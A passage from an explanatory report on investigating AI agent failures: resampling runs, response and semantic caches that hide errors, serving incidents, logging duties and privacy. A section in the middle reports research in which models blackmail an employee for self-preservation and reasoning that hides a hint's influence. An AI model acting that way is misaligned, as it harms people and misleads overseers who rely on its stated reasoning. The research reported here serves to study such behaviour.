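Suppose each estimate uses ten runs, and three runs fail in the first estimate with neither step held. That gives 30% instead of the true 9%, which happens about one time in 20. If the software makes a new estimate for every order, most later ones will have zero, one or two failures, and the average will move towards 9%. If it caches the first estimate, it will use 30% for every order. Even if all the other estimates are exactly right, each step will then receive 35 points instead of 45.5.

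The cache also hides the error. The software calculates its confidence interval from how much the results vary between orders, counting each order as new evidence. After 1,000 orders the interval will be very narrow but centred on the wrong number. This is the same mistake as counting 100 cached passes as 100 fresh runs, except that here it would give the investigator a precise-looking explanation of an incident.

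Shah validated both methods only on simulated models whose causes were known in advance. These tests show that the calculations recover the right answer when the assumptions hold, but not how well they work on a real agent with real tools, which Shah puts outside the method's scope. The software can measure how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah doesn't report that rate.

### Where real coding agents went wrong

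Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on real agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They studied a coding agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, that tried to fix bugs in open-source software. They took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in some attempts but not others. They restored each run at many points, let the agent continue 8 to 32 times from most of these points, and recorded how often it fixed the bug.

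In one run, 9 of 32 continuations started before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 started after it did. At that step, the agent searched for a file and focused on the wrong part of the program. The search looks harmless in the transcript, and the agent hadn't yet changed any code. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the success rate came at or before the agent's first edit.

In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for as much as half of the loss in the agent's chances of success. Even where there was a largest drop, it was hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their whole procedure, it identified the right step in only 28% of repeats.

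They did better at finding what they call the point of no return, which they could establish for every run. From that point on, the data had to rule out a success rate of 15% or more at their chosen confidence level. This typically took 24 continuations without a success. By the bound from the section on probability, 24 failures in a row still allow a success rate of nearly 12%, so recovery was unlikely but still possible.

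The experiment also tested the usual way of explaining a failure, which is to read the transcript. Four OpenAI models read each failed run and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. Shen and colleagues measured that chance before and after 95 of the steps the models named, and it didn't fall at 64 of them. A human engineer did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The two newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

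This is strong evidence against relying on a transcript alone to explain a failure, although the exact figures call for some caution. The largest drop is an uncertain estimate, so some answers that missed it may have been right. About a quarter of the selected runs were unusable because their commands printed values that changed on every replay. Each continuation also had only the steps left over from the original run, which makes late recovery harder. The failures were unfixed bugs rather than harmful actions, but an investigator could count forbidden refunds in the same way.

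### Resampling the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an investigator may be wrong to read the motive straight from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) treats this reasoning the same way as an agent's steps, cutting it off at a chosen sentence and letting the model continue many times.

One study used a well-known test scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee. For each of four open-weight models, it collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence in them. Some of the reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A transcript with such a statement seems, on its own, to explain the blackmail.

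Deleting such a sentence isn't a fair test, because the model may make the same point again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, then compared the outcomes. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, fewer than for any other kind of sentence, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the employee about the affair, had a larger effect.

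Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly justifications for a decision the model reached in another way. The result doesn't rule out a drive for self-preservation that affects the model without appearing in its text. In a separate experiment, they gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They picked cases where the model followed the hint but never mentioned it, then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had influenced the reasoning gradually, without any single sentence revealing it.

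How an investigator edits the reasoning also matters. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate barely changed. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. Someone who tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubt makes no difference. Edits to an agent's conversation may mislead in the same way, so an edit that has no effect is weak evidence against a suspected cause.

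### How likely the failure was

The estimated likelihood of a failure depends on where the investigator starts the fresh runs. In the earlier example, the support agent misreads the refund policy in 4% of runs and then pays a forbidden refund half the time. Fresh runs from the customer's first message would fail 2% of the time, while runs that continue from the misreading would fail 50% of the time. The company needs the 2% figure to estimate how many customers the problem affects. The 50% figure shows how well the remaining protections prevent a forbidden refund once the agent has misread the policy.

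The incident itself shouldn't count towards the estimated failure rate, because the investigator chose the case for having failed. If 20 fresh runs from the first message all pass, including the incident would give an estimate of 1 in 21, or about 5%. The 20 passes alone are consistent with any rate up to 14%, and the incident shows only that the rate isn't zero.

The number of runs from each point limits what an investigator can conclude. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) resumed a computer-network repair agent four times from each recorded state. Of 102 states just before an action to be scored, 85 led to no successful repairs and 16 led to four. Together, these results suggest that the outcome was usually settled before the action. For any one state, though, four failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 53%.

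Adding runs soon takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, although 55 of those only tested the models' answers. The network researchers estimated that scoring every action in 30 runs would take more than 114,000 resumed runs and about 6,000 hours of GPU time. For a single incident, an investigator can avoid most of that computation by resampling only from the start and from the few steps where the agent could have refused.

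The fresh runs also have to use the model that failed. *Repair or Resample?* reports that its records give the model name `deepseek-v4-flash` but no confirmed version. If a provider has updated the model since an incident, new runs will measure the updated model's failure rate. They may show that customers are now safer, or less safe, but they can't show how likely the original failure was.

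## Evidence from deployed systems and real incidents

Some companies test an agent on fresh runs and then serve customers from a response cache. This reverses the usual distortion, because the tests show a range of answers while customers who ask the same question all get the same answer.

### Production services that store answers

Algolia, a search company, caches answers by default in Agent Studio, its product for building customer-facing agents. According to Algolia, the cache applies only to the first message in a conversation and keeps each answer for 90 days unless the app has a different retention setting. The playground, where developers try out an agent, always bypasses the cache. A developer could ask a support agent about the returns policy 50 times there and get 50 fresh answers, while every customer who opens with that question gets the same stored answer.

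Three other services let developers choose whether to cache responses. OpenRouter announced a response cache on 30 April 2026 and warns in its guide that the cache returns stored answers at any temperature setting. Cloudflare offers one in AI Gateway, which passes requests on to model providers. NVIDIA includes one in NeMo Relay, software that sits between an agent and its models and tools.

| Service | On by default? | What it stores | How long |
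|---|---|---|---|
| Algolia Agent Studio | Yes | Answers to the first message in a conversation | 90 days by default |
| OpenRouter | No | Any successful response | 5 minutes by default, 24 hours at most |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | No | Answers to identical requests, or to requests with the same custom key | 1 minute to 1 month |
| NVIDIA NeMo Relay | No | Answers at temperature zero, unless the developer includes others | 1 hour by default |

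These pages show what the products do, but not how many deployed agents use the caches.

A production cache can mislead an investigator in two ways. Suppose a customer complains about a harmful answer from the support agent. If the investigator tries the question in Algolia's playground, the model will probably give a good answer and the complaint will look like a rare accident, even though the cache may still be giving the harmful answer to every new customer who asks. If the investigator instead sends the question through the production system 100 times, the harmful answer comes back every time, and the model appears to always fail when it may fail only once in 50 attempts.

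When a customer asks Algolia's chat widget to regenerate an answer, the request skips the cache, and the new answer doesn't replace the stored one. A bad answer can therefore look fixed to that customer while the next person who asks the same question still gets it.

The cache can also change which safety checks run. In NeMo Relay, a cache hit skips the model and any processing step that comes after the cache. NVIDIA's own guardrails run before the cache by default, so they still apply to stored answers. If a developer adds a policy check after the cache, it will run in every uncached test but will be skipped whenever production traffic hits the cache.

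### One answer for 10,000 customers

Suppose 10,000 customers open with the same question about returns, and 2% of the model's answers are harmful, perhaps because they give the wrong deadline. If the model generates a new answer for each customer, about 200 customers get a harmful one, and the number will nearly always be between 170 and 230. If a cache that never expires gives everyone the first answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a harmful answer and a 2% chance that all 10,000 do, so the average is still 200.

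A cache that expires is in between. If the customers arrive evenly over a day, the lifetime of a stored answer determines how many of them share it.

| How long an answer lasts | Separate answers in the day | Customers per answer | Chance that nobody is harmed | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 10,000 | 1 | Practically zero | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | about 35 | 0.3% | 200 |
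| 1 hour | 24 | about 417 | 62% | 200 |
| A day or more | 1 | 10,000 | 98% | 200 |

These arrangements can differ in safety even when their averages are equal. A company may be able to compensate 200 customers but not 10,000. However, a single stored answer is easy to check and correct, because someone can read it before any customer does, and deleting it once fixes the problem for everyone who asks later. The 100 fresh runs of a release test estimate the chance that the cache will store a harmful answer, but someone has to read the stored answer to find out whether it is harmful.

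NeMo Relay's `bypass_rate` option sends a random share of cacheable calls to the live model and tries to replace the stored answer with the new one. At a rate of 10%, the 10,000 customers would receive about 1,000 separate answers if every replacement succeeded. The standard deviation of the number harmed would fall to about 60, compared with 1,400 for a cache that never refreshes and 14 for fresh generation. However, this setting would also replace an answer that someone had carefully reviewed, possibly with one of the harmful 2%.

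Red-team tests that generate a new response each time may overstate the danger of repeating an identical prompt when the deployed agent has an exact-match cache, but an attacker can still reach the live model by changing one word.

### Wrong answers from semantic caches

A semantic cache can return an answer that was right for the question that produced it but wrong for the one a customer has just asked. Fresh tests of the model can't show this failure. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription, which can get a high similarity score even though a customer who wants to pause shouldn't get instructions for cancelling.

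The experiment replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache that reused an answer when the similarity score passed a fixed threshold. Both figures in each table cell are shares of all requests.

| Similarity required | Chat prompts: served from cache / wrong | Web searches: served from cache / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.2% | 28.1% / 4.7% |
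| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.7% | 10.9% / 1.4% |

The benchmark greatly overstates error rates at high similarity because it counts a reused answer as wrong whenever the two questions belong to different groups, even if they differ only in word order. One person who checked a sample without seeing the labels judged most of the supposedly wrong reuses acceptable. Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that, at a similarity of 0.97 or more, 82% of the answers counted as wrong for chat prompts and 88% of those for searches were reusable. Applying those estimates to the 0.97 row lowers the wrong answers to about 0.9% of chat requests and 0.6% of search requests. These figures are rough because the check covered only 99 items.

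The checker agreed with the benchmark's labels more often at lower similarity, but still disagreed with many of them. Among matches between 0.80 and 0.97, it judged 23% of the answers labeled wrong to be reusable and rejected 9% of those labeled right. The high error rates at a threshold of 0.80 therefore partly reflect real errors.

Real customer-support traffic was harder still. Xin and Abouelseoud took 60,000 exchanges between customers and Amazon's support account on Twitter, and treated two questions as equivalent only if Amazon had sent nearly the same reply to both. By that standard, a reply was reusable for only 1% to 1.5% of the matches at similarities between 0.80 and 0.97. The standard is strict, because two differently worded replies can both answer a question, but the result still suggests that a threshold chosen on public benchmarks could do badly on a support agent's traffic.

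A company can monitor these errors by sending a random share of would-be hits to the live model. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, use such audits to keep wrong answers below a chosen limit. If the audit share is φ and *A* audited answers would have been wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers that customers received is

*A* × (1 − φ)/φ

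If 10% of answers are audited and three of those are wrong, about 27 customers received wrong answers. The estimate is right on average even if the mix of questions changes over time, because the audits are chosen at random. In tests with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% of queries, the method always stayed within the limit, while a fixed threshold of 0.97 exceeded it by as much as tenfold. The tenfold figure is probably too high, because it matches the error rate on the chat benchmark whose labels Xin and Abouelseoud found unreliable.

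NVIDIA's `bypass_rate` provides the random sample needed to audit an exact-match cache, but its documentation describes only replacing the old answer with the new one. To detect errors, the developer would have to save both answers and compare them.

An audit that compares cached responses with the live model's also can't detect mistakes that the model makes every time. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a semantic cache called vCache on agents whose live accuracy was between 8% and 38%. Depending on the model, 62% to 92% of cache hits were wrong when compared with the correct answers. The live model was wrong about as often, so the cache had mostly preserved existing errors.

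Caching is also harder for agents because their answers often depend on a single number in the question. In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) put a semantic cache in front of an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment. The cache served 36 of 80 queries, including nine that should have gone to the agent. Most of the errors involved questions that differed only in the machine or sensor, such as Chiller 6 and Chiller 9. A support agent would face the same problem with order numbers. The researchers counted a hit as correct if the query paraphrased a stored one, and didn't grade the answers.

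*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 synthetic instructions, each of which needed its own answer. Every hit from GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, was therefore wrong. The paper's own tool, GenCache, stores a small program that builds a new answer from the details of each instruction. About 2% of its answers were wrong on the simplest set. The test was designed to make reuse fail, so it doesn't estimate how often GPTCache fails on ordinary traffic.

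### Serving faults that a stored answer would hide

No public incident report appears to attribute a wrong conclusion about an agent's safety to response caching or replay. This is weak evidence that such errors haven't occurred, because an investigator can't discover one from a log that doesn't show which responses were cached or replayed. Public accounts of other faults do describe problems that caching would have hidden.

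Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's postmortem:

- **Misrouted requests.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of them.
- **Corrupted output.** A misconfiguration caused errors in token generation. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
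- **A compiler fault.** A hidden bug in the software that prepares models for Google's TPU chips affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The bug was in an operation that picks out the likeliest tokens.

Suppose a team had filled a test cache with Sonnet 4's answers on 24 August and kept them for two weeks. Its nightly tests would have passed throughout the period of corrupted output because none of them would have called the faulty servers. A production cache that stored a corrupted answer on 25 August and kept it for 90 days could have continued sending that answer to customers until late November, long after Anthropic had repaired the servers.

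Tests that generated new responses instead of replaying cached ones might still have missed the misrouting. According to Anthropic's postmortem, it began on 5 August, when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A test of 100 independent requests would have had a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages were likely to follow it. If all 100 requests had shared one route, the chance would have been only 0.8%. A test with 100 newly generated answers can therefore amount to little more than one sample of the serving system.

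The misrouting rate also varied by hosting service. On Amazon's service for accessing Claude, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A team that tested through Amazon and deployed through Anthropic would have measured much less misrouting than its customers encountered.

The faults were hard to reconstruct because each one produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Engineers had found the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). That day's entries also add Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. A full replay would not have helped locate any of these causes, since it returns the same bad text whichever server is at fault. The engineers needed the original requests and a way to run them again on the suspect machines.

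### An agent that lost its earlier reasoning

Three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work worse in spring 2026, and one of them shows why investigators need the exact request. On 26 March, Anthropic began removing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The software was supposed to do this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

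If a log contained every request in full, an investigator could have compared two consecutive requests and seen that the earlier reasoning was missing. If it contained only the user's messages and Claude's replies, the investigator would have had to rebuild the requests. A correct rebuild would have restored the missing reasoning, and Claude would then have worked normally.

Replay speed could also have hidden the fault. The software removes the reasoning only after a long break, but a recorded session with a 90-minute break may take seconds to replay. To expose the fault, the test would have to reproduce the recorded times as well as the answers.

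Another change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, it hurt the quality of Claude's code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Recorded answers can't show such an effect because they predate the instruction.

Anthropic made three changes that affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal evaluations and its staff's own use of the product caught none of them. InfoQ also describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files. An investigator can use such files to find when an agent started to behave differently, but needs to know what the provider changed to find out why. Outsiders learned that only when Anthropic published its account.

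### A cache that returned another person's data

The best-documented caching fault in a widely used AI product is from March 2023, and it involved account data rather than model answers. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a fast store called Redis, and many requests shared the same connections to it. OpenAI explains how the connections went wrong:

1. The server asked for one user's data, then cancelled the request before reading the reply.
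2. The reply stayed in the connection.
3. The server reused the connection for a second user and read the first user's data.
4. Usually this caused an error. If the data happened to be of the expected type, the second user saw it.

The fault may have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who used the service in one nine-hour period. OpenAI searched its logs and combined several sources of data to identify the people affected. It had confirmed no cases of the same exposure before 20 March but did not rule them out. It then improved its logging so that it could detect the problem, and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

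No amount of testing the model would have revealed this fault. A developer who carelessly caches an agent's tool results can create a similar one. Suppose the support agent has a tool called `list_my_orders`, which takes no arguments because the system already knows who is logged in. NeMo Relay's cache key for tool results doesn't include the customer's identity, so a cached result could show one customer's orders to another. NVIDIA warns developers not to cache such tools, and NeMo Relay doesn't cache a tool's results until a developer marks the tool as safe.

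Caching the results of actions is also dangerous. If a developer cached the refund tool's responses, a repeated call would return the earlier success message without issuing a refund. The agent would then tell the customer that the money was on its way.

### What an investigator needs in the log

*Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) recommends saving the model version, the build number, any retrieved text, and the inputs and outputs of each step. In its example of a mistaken share sale, the broker's system reports success and raises no alert, so a record of successful calls isn't enough.

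The cases above suggest a somewhat longer list.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact request, as the model received it | Rebuilding it from the conversation could have hidden Claude Code's missing reasoning |
| Model version, hosting service and the provider's request ID | The 2025 faults affected some models and services far more than others |
| Settings, instructions and build number | One harmful instruction in Claude Code lasted only four days |
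| Tool results and retrieved text, with times | Algolia's stored answers can rely on search results that have since changed |
| Whether each answer was live or stored, its age, and the ID of the original answer | Otherwise one answer can look like many |
| The customer each piece of data belongs to | OpenAI's cache returned valid data to the wrong people |

Investigators can easily miss that an answer came from a cache. OpenRouter gives every cache hit a new ID and creation time, so 100 copies of one answer look like 100 separate generations to anyone who checks only those fields. The copies do report zero tokens of usage, and a response header marks them as hits. In NeMo Relay, token counts don't reliably identify hits, because an ordinary hit returns the original usage figures unchanged. NeMo Relay instead emits a separate record that labels each call as a hit, a miss or a bypass, and can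 include the age of the stored answer. That record contains neither the prompt nor the answer, so an investigator also needs the full log.

Investigators should also copy the cache before anyone clears it, because deleting a harmful answer, the obvious first step in protecting customers, may destroy the only copy of what they saw. Short-lived caches delete this evidence automatically. OpenRouter's default setting removes a stored answer five minutes after the model wrote it, probably before the first complaint arrives.

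*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as a hidden instruction on a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, the paper proposes giving investigators activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases rarely contain this material because much of it is private. The activity logs could easily include a label showing whether each answer was live or stored. Without one, an investigator might look for a reasoning error in a run that only replayed stored answers.

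### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes some of these duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A support agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside that class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. The logs must be useful for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields to save, so a company could keep event logs without recording every full request or marking cache hits.

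Article 73 requires the supplier to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The supplier must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Clearing a response cache could be such an alteration. A company that needs to stop a harmful answer quickly would do better to bypass the cache and preserve its contents.

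As adopted, the Act applied most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, including logging, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so companies need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date. Since 2 August 2025, suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

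### The privacy cost of recordings

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a run contains whatever customers told the agent. For the support agent, that could include names, addresses, order histories and complaints about health products. NeMo Relay stores model answers and tool results without removing personal details. NVIDIA's privacy filters change only the monitoring data, so a developer could see clean logs and overlook the private text in the cache. The cache key is also sensitive because, as NVIDIA points out, someone could guess a request, compute its fingerprint and see whether it matches the key.

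Privacy settings can also determine whether an agent serves cached answers. Algolia turns caching off when an app retains no data, and OpenRouter does so for accounts that require zero data retention. The same agent with the same instructions could therefore serve stored answers at one company and fresh ones at another.

Removing personal details before saving a recording protects customers but weakens the evidence. If the software replaces a customer's name and order number, the saved request differs from the one the model received, so a live rerun may turn out differently. Full replay can still work if the software makes the same replacements everywhere, but it can't show that the agent confused two customers if both names were replaced with "customer".

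Restricting access to conversations can also hinder an investigation. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bad answers harder to find and reproduce. The same controls protected the privacy of the great majority of users, whose conversations had nothing to do with the faults.

A company can reduce the conflict between protecting customers' privacy and keeping evidence by storing different records for different lengths of time. Model versions, settings, times and labels showing whether each response was live or stored reveal relatively little about customers, so the company could keep them for months. It could delete full recordings after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem, and require a second person's approval to open them. The deletion date should depend on how quickly complaints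 arrive. If customers usually notice a wrongly refused refund on their next monthly statement, recordings deleted after two weeks will often be gone before anyone reports the problem.
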